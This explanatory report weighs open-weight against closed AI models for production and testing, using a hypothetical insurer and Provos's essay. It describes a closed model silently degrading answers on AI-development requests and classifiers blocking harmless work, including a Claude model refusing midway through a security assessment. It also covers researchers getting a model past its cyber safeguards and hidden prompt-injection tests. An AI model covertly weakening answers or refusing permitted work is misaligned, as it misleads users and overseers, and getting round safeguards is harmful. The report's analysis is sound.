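# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models: Which to Run in Production and Which to Use for Testing

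## What open-weight and closed models are, and the ways to run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a cloud company licensed to offer it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, for example, and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Organisations that build products on language models have to choose between the two kinds, or mix them, both for the product and for testing it. The choice affects quality, and it also determines who can change the model, who sees the data and who has to repair the service when it breaks.

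### Weights, and what developers release with them

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by. The developer sets them during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting each weight to improve the predictions. The developer then saves the weights in a file, and anyone with that file, a fairly short program and enough hardware can run the model.

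Running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site ITHome. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model still takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single machine with consumer graphics cards can handle.

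Running a model requires neither its training data nor its training code, so a developer can publish the weights and keep everything else private. Most developers who publish weights do this, which is why "open-weight" and "open source" mean different things. Source code is written by programmers, and others can read it and rebuild the program from it. A weights file is closer to the compiled program. People can run it, and can alter it by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), but they cannot work out from it how the developer made it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite Meta's Llama models as an example of this difference, because the licence is restrictive and Meta supplies code for running the models but not for training them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the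 Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Mozilla also gives an example of a full release, by a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum of seven levels:

- Outsiders cannot use the model at all (Google's Flamingo).
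- People can use it only inside a particular application (the image generator Midjourney v7).
- Other companies' software can send it requests through an application programming interface, or API (Claude 4).
- Customers can also fine-tune it through the API, while the weights stay with the developer (GPT-5).
- Anyone can download the weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1).
- Anyone can download weights, data and code, but the licence limits what they may do with them (BLOOM, from the BigScience project).
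- Anyone can download all of it and use it without restriction.

"Closed" usually covers the top four. The spectrum combines how freely people can use a model with how much they can learn about how it was made. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores these separately in its Openness Index, with up to 6 points for availability and up to 12 for transparency about data, methods and code. Licences can also differ between sizes of the same model. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes how Alibaba put a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open source licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive one. Deployers therefore have to read the licence for the exact model and size they plan to use.

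A model's place on the spectrum can also change. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model appeared on Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026 with a promise of weights by 4 November, so for its first twelve days it was in practice a closed model. RedMonk puts the usual wait for weights at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred or more for American ones, if the weights are released at all. An open-weight model cannot become closed again. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall published weights or make sure that users adopt a corrected version. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every customer at once, including those who liked the old behaviour.

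### An insurer's assistant

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that drafts replies to claims. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe, the insurer's software gathers the claim form, the policy wording and any earlier letters, and sends them to a language model with instructions. A claims handler then corrects the model's draft and sends it. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that builds a model into a product or process and puts it to use. If the insurer calls a model on another company's servers, that company is the provider, whether it developed the model or only hosts it.

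Drafting replies to real claims is production use. The request path is the chain of components that must all be working for a draft to appear: the handler's screen, the claims system, the network, the server that runs the model, and often a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block them. When any of these fails, both the handler and the claimant have to wait.

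Offline use is use outside that path. One example is evaluation, which means measuring a system on chosen cases. The insurer might keep 500 old claims for which it knows the right answer, run them through the assistant overnight before every change, and count how often the draft cites the correct clause and the correct sum. To avoid reading 500 drafts each time, the insurer may use a judge model, a model that grades the output of another. Another example is red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find failures before others do. A tester could hide an instruction to accept the full claim in a scanned plumber's invoice, then check whether the draft complies. If a model used for this work is unavailable for a night, the results come a day late, but policyholders aren't affected.

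The overnight run also detects drift, a less visible problem in which the service's behaviour changes while the deployer's own code stays the same. If the scores drop one week and the insurer has changed nothing, the service has drifted. The remedy is pinning, which means fixing the exact version of the model so that it changes only when the deployer decides. How far a deployer can pin a model depends on who holds the weights.

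### Four arrangements behind two labels

"Open" and "closed" describe what the developer has published, not where the model runs, which matters at least as much to the insurer. The insurer has four realistic ways to get its drafts.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who sees the claims data | Who keeps it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's API | The developer | The developer | The insurer and the developer | The developer |
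| Closed model through a cloud company | The developer and, under licence, usually the cloud company | The developer and the cloud company, which decides what it offers and for how long | The insurer and the cloud company; the developer too, if the terms allow | Usually the cloud company |
| Hosted open-weight endpoint | The host, and anyone else who downloads them | The host, for its own service | The insurer and the host | The host |
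| Self-hosting | The insurer, and anyone else who downloads them | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, plus its landlord if it rents the hardware |

Although the model is open, an insurer using a hosted open-weight endpoint is in much the same day-to-day position as a customer of a closed model. It sends claims data to another company's servers and relies on that company to serve the model it advertises. But the insurer can switch to another host that offers the same weights, or download them and run the model itself. Some buyers reach hosts through an intermediary, which is convenient but adds another component to the request path. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, describes one such intermediary, OpenRouter, which connects customers to hundreds of models from dozens of providers through a single interface.

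The software can be easy to change when moving between these arrangements. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro with a general-purpose command that works with any service that follows OpenAI's request format, and needed little more than a new address and key. Differences in contracts, operations and trust are harder to handle.

A trust boundary separates the components a deployer controls from those it must take on trust. With a provider of any sort, the model runs outside the insurer's trust boundary, and the insurer has black-box access, meaning it sees only the inputs and outputs. Self-hosting brings the model inside the boundary and gives the insurer white-box access, which means it can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity. However, the weights still come from someone else's training run and could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular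 trigger is present. Having the weights is not enough by itself to reveal a backdoor.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The gap varies with the test and, more than one would expect, with the day of the measurement.

The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December. They use the Progress Index, which estimates general capability by item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, so that models from different years can share a scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337,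 which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get worse in November, but a lag counted this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights, and then it drops. A new closed model doesn't change the lag in days but widens the gap in points. The lag also includes the delay in publishing weights. Measured from the model's first appearance on Moonshot's API, the lag would have been 52 days. This is why Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and why a figure without a date is nearly useless.

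An average over many days avoids some of this. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the lag becomes six months. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

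Mozilla's snapshot of 1 September 2026 showed a gap of five points on the same index. Mozilla also fitted a trend to data from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In this fit, open models trailed by about 4.4 months. Since the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, the closed leader could handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long. The open models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months, which would mean the gap was closing. But in Epoch AI's averages the gap widened slightly, so it seems too early to say which way it is moving.

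Gaps in points need particular care because the tests behind a score can change. On Artificial Analysis's other composite score, the Intelligence Index, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the best open-weight models six points behind at the end of April. Mozilla found a three-point gap in September, and in October Willison reported 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) then put the gap at 11 to 12 points on 4 December. Stronger closed models had come out in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also moved from version 4.3.2 of the index, which used ten tests, to version 5.0.1, which used a different selection of nine. The published scores do not show how much of the increase came from each change. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and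 colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole history of the gap with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era.

Narrower tests mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's results, lists open models as six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (September). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months when it ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. Earlier models had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

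Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. Epoch AI lists the same problem among the limits of its estimate. It also notes that closed developers hold back some of their strongest models, but this matters little to deployers, who cannot buy those models. In late 2026, open models seem to be three to six months behind on broad public tests, and the lag is likely longer on work that no benchmark resembles.

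The insurer's work may well fall in that last category. Mozilla found that open-weight models matched closed ones in some areas, such as building web pages, but that closed models clearly led in professional knowledge work. Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points above Kimi K3 there, which under the standard Elo formula means winning about 63 comparisons in 100. The gap was wider in a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 1,500 pages, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. The insurer might have that much text to search in a disputed injury claim, though not in a claim for a burst pipe.

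The gap widens further for anyone who self-hosts, because their hardware limits which models they can run. The headline comparisons use the largest open-weight models, which most insurers would have to access through a hosting provider. When Mozilla sorted models by the equipment they need, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below.

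## The argument for open weights in production and closed models in testing

In *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, the security engineer Niels Provos (2026) recommends running production on open-weight models and keeping frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, for offline work. This is nearly the reverse of the insurer's obvious plan, which would be to use the strongest model it can buy, a closed one, for real claims and to save money on testing.

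Provos used to be a Distinguished Engineer at Google and later headed security at Stripe, according to Wilson's *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models*. The essay came out on 14 June 2026, five days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. By then Anthropic had withdrawn a hidden safeguard that weakened some of the model's answers, and had switched the model off for all customers after a government order. Companies were also overspending on AI. Uber, for example, had used up its yearly budget for Anthropic's tools in a few months. Provos sees dependence on the vendor as the underlying problem and the bills as a symptom of it.

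### The premises

The essay does not number its steps. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. A component in the request path should be one the deployer can fix, inspect and keep running.
2. The price, policy, behaviour and availability of a closed service can change while the deployer's code stays the same.
3. Open weights that the deployer runs itself do not change in this way.
4. Open-weight models are good enough for the production task.
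5. Offline work tolerates changes in the model.
6. Frontier models add most in evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic data (artificial examples for training or testing).

Conclusion: deployers should run production on self-hosted open-weight models and use closed frontier models offline.

Premises 1 to 3 are the reasons not to run closed models in production, and given premise 4, the deployer has something to run instead. Premise 5 shows only that a closed model does little harm offline. Premise 6 is needed to explain why anyone should pay for one there, since the insurer could otherwise use open weights for everything. Most of the essay is about premise 2. It gives premise 4 a few sentences, on the narrowing gap and the author's own experiments, and premise 6 little more than a list of uses.

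Before choosing between open and closed models, Provos would use ordinary deterministic code wherever it works, and he thinks most problems need no model. The insurer's code can check whether a policy was in force on the day the pipe burst and subtract the excess. It gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can test it. Only the wording of the letter needs a model, and there he would use open weights. He would turn to frontier models last and keep them outside the trust boundary.

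### The trusted computing base

The essay's central claim is that "a frontier-lab API does not belong inside your trusted computing base". *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) uses "trusted computing base", an old term in computer security, to mean the small part of a system that its security depends on. The rest of the system, usually far larger, can misbehave without letting an attacker in.

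In his lecture notes *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, Wagner distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy" components. A component is trusted if its misbehaviour could defeat the security goal, and trustworthy if relying on it would be justified. His main example is an archive of government emails that nobody must be able to delete. If every official's computer saved its own copies, the trusted base, or set of trusted components, would include every email program, operating system and administrator in the government. If a printer instead put each email on a continuous roll of paper in a locked room, with a ratchet that let the roll turn only one way, the base would include only the ratchet and the room. A small base is easier to get right. At the 1 to 5 defects per thousand lines that Wagner gives as the industry norm, 1,000 lines of code contain a handful of mistakes and 100,000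 lines contain hundreds.

The essay's author has long been interested in shrinking the base. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits the OpenSSH remote login server into two processes. One handles network traffic and has almost no privileges. For anything sensitive, it must send a request to the second, privileged process, which checks each request before acting on it. An attacker who takes over the first process therefore gains very little.

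The concept fits language models less well than the essay implies, partly because Lampson and colleagues leave availability out of their model. They ask only that a system be "fail-secure": when an untrusted part breaks, the system may refuse access it should have granted, but it must not grant access it should have refused. By that standard, a closed model that vanishes overnight fails safely, because the insurer's handlers get no drafts but no claimant's data leaks. The risk of losing the model is still a good reason to avoid depending on it, but that risk concerns reliability rather than security.

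A bigger difficulty is that a trusted base should be small enough to verify, and nobody can verify a model with trillions of weights, whoever owns the server. Provos similarly argues in *IronCurtain*, about his open-source software for running AI agents, that a language model cannot enforce security policy, because with the same prompt it might block a dangerous action today and approve it tomorrow. His software therefore treats every model, open or closed, as untrusted and turns the user's plain-English instructions into fixed rules. A separate trusted process then allows each action, blocks it or refers it to a human, according to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026).

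The two positions are compatible if "inside the boundary" means that the deployer controls the model, not that security should rest on it. The insurer can run the weights itself and still put the payment limit in ordinary code, where a bad draft cannot raise it. The essay's claim is right even in the strict sense for one goal, keeping claims data confidential. A provider that receives this data could leak it, so the provider is part of the trusted base unless the insurer hosts the model itself.

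### Owning a copy

Premise 3 depends on having a copy of the model. If a closed developer sold the insurer a permanent licence to keep a model on the insurer's servers, the insurer could pin the model and keep it running even though the weights had never been published. Publication adds benefits such as a choice of hosts, outside scrutiny and, if the licence allows, the right to modify the model. It is also how most deployers can realistically get a copy.

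The essay is inconsistent about hosted open-weight endpoints, where the insurer has no copy of the weights. Provos writes that open weights keep the model under the deployer's control wherever it runs, but later says that calling the hosted API of Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, would only swap one foreign vendor for another. The later statement follows from his premises, because a host can raise its prices, alter its software or drop the model, just as a closed service can under premise 2.

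Still, the insurer can move to another host with the same weights. This suggests a weaker and more plausible version of premise 1, that the deployer should be able to *replace* any component in the request path before its absence does serious harm. After all, the insurer doesn't inspect or repair its electricity supply either. A hosted endpoint can meet this weaker standard, provided the insurer has tried a second host. A closed model can sometimes meet it too, if a rival's model does the job equally well.

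In the essay, Provos also advises deployers to save every request and answer, along with any visible reasoning, and to use these records to train an open-weight replacement. He writes that a team that did so could recover most of the capability it had been renting, but he gives no measurement.

*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* reports that a workflow Provos built on IronCurtain found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, first with Claude models and then with the open-weight GLM 5.1. But GLM 5.1 ran on Z.AI's servers throughout, so his experiments fall between the arrangements compared here. A smaller model he tried could not run the workflow, and he calls local inference on ordinary workstations an aspiration. The result shows that an open-weight model can do demanding work, but not that a typical deployer can host one. It is also weak evidence about drafting letters while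 a handler waits, because hunting for flaws doesn't require quick responses.

A copy of the weights also secures only the current model. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that future releases are not inevitable, because training is expensive and publishing the weights does not pay for it. The essay attributes today's releases to temporary conditions, such as overinvestment, prestige and the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that a Chinese developer that overtook them would probably stop publishing its weights. An insurer that pinned a model in 2026 might want a successor in 2029 and find that nobody had released one with open weights.

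Governments can still restrict a company that has its own copy of a model, although Provos suggests otherwise. No order can delete the file from every computer, but a law can forbid a company to use it. Anthropic, which opposes such a ban, mentioned reports in July 2026 that American officials were considering one on Chinese open-weight models.

### Coding assistants and release gates

Provos makes an exception for coding assistants, which are often closed models and accounted for much of the spending in his opening examples. He defends this use because the deployer keeps the code, can review it, and can still run it if the assistant goes offline.

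That answers the worry about availability, but faults in the code remain after the assistant is gone, so the exception depends on the review. In an interview with Resilient Cyber, he described asking a coding model to extend a carefully structured project. The model did not use the functions he had written to check that users were logged in, and wrote raw code instead. He noticed, but a hurried reviewer might not have. He is also stricter in his own work than the exception requires. He keeps Fable 5 away from code that matters because he compares its hidden safeguard to a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that secretly produces faulty output when it is compiling a rival.

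Where review is effective, the same reasoning applies to more than code. The insurer could have a closed model write 200 standard letters, have its lawyers approve them, and use ordinary software to pick the right one for each reply. The closed model would have drafted every reply without being in the request path.

A closed model is harder to justify in an evaluation that every release must pass. Suppose a change in policy terms makes the assistant quote the wrong excess. An engineer fixes the instructions by noon, but the insurer's rules require a run of the 500 old claims, graded by a closed judge model, and the judge is unavailable until the next day. Handlers get faulty drafts all afternoon, so the outage affects claimants even though the judge handles no live requests. An update that makes the judge more lenient may do more damage, since a bad release can then pass without anyone noticing.

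So premise 5 is true of some offline work but not all of it. It depends on how long a model can be missing or wrong before users are affected. That is seconds in the request path, but it may be hours for a release gate and months for a yearly red-teaming exercise. The insurer can depend less on a gate by keeping a second judge and letting a named person approve urgent fixes, but it has to arrange both beforehand.

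### The opposite division

Many organisations do the opposite, or would defend doing so, with closed models in production and open weights for security work and research. The first reason to use closed models in production is quality. They still lead, and by more in professional work than in some other areas. The provider also maintains the safeguards, updating the safety classifiers and watching for abuse. On this view, it is partly a benefit that the service changes while the deployer's code stays the same.

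Anthropic argues that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. But its concern there is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, and it says that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. It ranks that danger second, behind authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. It also agrees that open weights give customers greater control. Managed safeguards give the insurer the more modest benefit of not having to build and maintain its own filters.

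Large companies usually seem to run closed models in production. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were "far from the norm" at large companies in August, though more popular in highly regulated industries. IWB Blog (2026) quotes their share of enterprise spending on language models as 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Yet Gillin cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, in which the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because Vercel's customers are not a sample of large companies and open models are cheaper. If closed models cost six times as much, the average that IWB Blog reports from research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, 56% of tokens would account for only $0.56/(0.56 + 0.44 \times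 6) \approx 18\%$ of spending.

The 11% figure comes from Jesse Zhang, who runs Decagon, a company that sells customer-service agents. Zhang expects production to move to open weights, but for different reasons from Provos. A company with a new product wants the smartest general model because it doesn't yet know what users will ask. Once it knows, it wants a small, fast model fine-tuned for that task, and IWB Blog quotes Zhang as saying that the frontier developers don't really sell one. About 90% of Decagon's workloads run on open models, mainly because customers won't wait eight seconds for every reply. Zhang's argument supports premise 4 for mature, narrow tasks without relying on premises 1 to 3. It is also a reason to keep a closed model in the request path while a product is new.

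The best example of the security argument for open weights in production comes from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has an interest in their success. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but safety guardrails on commercial APIs blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

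The training organisation SANS draws the milder lesson that frontier models are usually best but a local model sometimes makes more sense. The episode also counts against premise 5, because forensic work is outside the request path but could not realistically wait for a provider to change its policy.

Research also needs open weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls them "the lifeblood of open research" and says they allow widespread red-teaming. Examining a model's internal activity requires white-box access, and repeating an experiment in two years requires the same model to still exist. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by companies including Microsoft and Meta, adds that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. The letter also recommends reserving frontier models for "genuine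 frontier problems", so its signatories would not necessarily put closed models in production.

### What each side has to defend

Provos's division depends most on premise 4. Control over a model does little for the insurer if the model cites the wrong clause more often than a closed one would. His side also has to show that a deployer can keep its own servers running about as well as a provider does, since premise 3 is only that the weights will stay the same. Premise 6 requires frontier models to accept the testing work, but in Provos's own experience, reported in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, a Claude model completed two steps of a seven-step security assessment and then refused to continue.

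People who favor closed models in production and open weights in testing can accept premises 2 and 3, but they must reject premise 1. To do so, they have to show that a contract, a tested fallback or a second provider protects the deployer well enough without a copy of the model. They must also reject premise 4 for the task in question by showing that a closed model's extra quality matters there. For security work, they must argue that open-weight models are good enough, which is much like the claim they reject for production.

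## Control: who decides what the model will and will not do

Provos wants deployers to control whatever sits in the request path. With a language model, that control comes down to four powers, and a deployer can have some of them without the others:

- choosing the version, including when to move to a new one
- setting the refusal policy, meaning the rules on which requests get a proper answer
- changing the weights by fine-tuning
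- knowing when a safeguard has acted, whether it blocked a request, passed it to a different model or weakened the answer

The insurer's four arrangements divide these powers as follows.

| Arrangement | Choosing the version | Setting the refusal policy | Fine-tuning | Knowing when a safeguard acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's API | Among those the developer still offers | The insurer can add rules but not remove the developer's | Only if the developer offers it | What the developer reports |
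| Closed model through a cloud company | Among those the cloud company still offers | The same, plus any rules of the cloud company | Only if the cloud company offers it | What the developer reports and the cloud company passes on |
| Hosted open-weight endpoint | Among those the host offers, or at another host | The insurer can add rules but not remove the host's | If the host accepts altered weights | What the host reports about its own filters |
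| Self-hosting | Any version the insurer has saved | The insurer, starting from the refusals trained into the weights | Yes, if the licence allows it | Full knowledge of the filters it installed |

The insurer can make its assistant stricter in every arrangement, for example by instructing it to discuss only claims. Making it more permissive than the supplier wants is much harder without the weights. Even with the weights, some refusals remain from the developer's training, and the insurer has to find them and train them away.

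A model's weights also reflect its developer's views. Provos complains that American labs build their own country's idea of political balance into their models, which a European bank or an Indian insurer may not want in a business process. But a Chinese open-weight model has its own defaults. Provos found that Google's models behaved acceptably once he instructed them to follow independent international bodies on political questions, so a deployer can sometimes fix the problem without changing the weights.

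### How a closed service blocks a request

Suppose a small firm claims on its cyber policy after a hacking attack and attaches a technician's report that includes part of the attacker's script. The insurer's assistant, which runs on Claude Fable 5, sends the model the whole file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two stages of screening for cyber misuse. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If it flags something, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The script could therefore trigger a block even though nobody at the insurer mentioned hacking.

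In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request normally goes to an Opus model, which is less capable, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the insurer's software by default receives an empty reply with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and the handler gets no draft. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a deployer can arrange for another Claude model to answer instead. The response then names the model that answered, and later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The insurer has to monitor for refusals and substitutions itself, because a refusal arrives as a successful response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it.

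Customers who reach the model through a cloud company may have more to build. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its testing software, the software's automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own API and does nothing on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic now also supports automatic fallback on one version of its Google Cloud service. According to AWS documentation, Amazon's cloud returns the refusal and its category, but the insurer's own software has to handle the retry.

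Some of the blocked requests are harmless, and Anthropic expects this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) explains that requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between, such as finding a vulnerability, which helps both defenders and attackers. Because classifiers make mistakes, some harmful requests would get through if Anthropic set the boundary exactly where possible harm begins. Anthropic therefore also blocks some harmless requests near that point, and calls this extra range the "safety margin". The margin also limits jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a safeguard, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary still produces nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

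False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 requests, it will probably block the harmful one, along with about 100 harmless ones. Widening the safety margin, so that the classifier blocks more borderline requests, would block even more harmless ones.

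On 30 June Anthropic also announced a stricter cyber classifier. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, which led to the government order that took the model offline. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

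At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but the rate varies widely by kind of work. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding through typed commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with safeguards lifted, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 therefore lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, and a customer doing this kind of work paid for Fable 5 but got little more than Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests ordinary software repairs, the safeguards made almost no difference (80% against 80.3%).

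Biology questions were affected more at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though it soon got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, particularly for everyday questions such as what a lab result means. This improvement was still drift, because an insurer with medical reports in its injury claims would probably have noticed its assistant changing models often in July and much less in late August, although its own code had not changed.

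Anthropic has good reason to set a wide margin, because a missed attack could hurt many people, while a false alarm usually means one customer gets a worse answer. But that customer has no say in the margin, except that it can apply to a special access programme if its work is in security or biology. The same classifier also screens requests from the insurer and from would-be attackers, who may send very similar text.

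### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The launch announcement for Fable 5 described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival). All three notified the user. The first system card, published the same day, 9 June 2026, disclosed another safeguard that did not. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a model across many machines or designing AI chips. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes from the card, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, less effectively and without the user knowing, rather than hand them to another model.

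Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often a separate set that the service can switch on when needed. All three can leave an answer fluent and plausible. Anthropic later reported that early prototypes were cruder and made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

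Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect would be negligible for an insurer, but it might not be for the affected organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect around $0.03/0.1 = 30\%$ of their requests. AI developers are probably heavy users, which would lower the share, but the estimate still implies a substantial effect on a few customers.

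The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics including Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who called the policy "secret sabotage". Some people were angry that the model's best abilities were being withheld from AI researchers at all. The secrecy also worried people with no plans to build a frontier model. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, explains that even his small travel app uses a search-ranking model he trained himself. If Claude gave him bad advice on it, he could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had taken effect.

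Anthropic apologised the next day and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The system card's changelog records the revision on 11 June. The restriction remains, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Fable 5.2 still sends a narrow set of such requests to an Opus model.

Anthropic imposed the restriction partly because it feared speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service also already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also cited national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

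The reason for secrecy was more practical. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Hiding the safeguard does make it harder to evade, because people who see every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through, but they can't tell whether a mediocre answer is worth another try. Honest users can't tell either. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

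Provos illustrates this uncertainty by comparison with a compiler that secretly sabotages a rival. If the compiler refused the job, the engineer would notice and use another tool. With Fable 5, the engineer could not tell a hidden policy from a bad prompt, a bug in their own code or the model's normal variation. Provos adds that Anthropic did not commit to never using such a safeguard again.

The problem is, if anything, harder to detect than the comparison suggests. An engineer can check a suspect program against the output of a second compiler, but a language model's answers normally vary between attempts, so finding a small, selective decline would take many repeated trials on the right kind of request. The comparison is less fair about disclosure, since Anthropic announced the policy on launch day and hid only each use of it.

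The episode also counts against part of Provos's division of labour, because a closed model that silently weakens its answers can spoil an evaluation as easily as a product. Understanding AI reports that critics had this worry about academic benchmarking.

Open weights don't solve the whole problem either, because a developer could train a model to do badly on certain topics before publishing it, and users would see no notice. But the developer cannot add such a limit later to a copy the insurer already holds.

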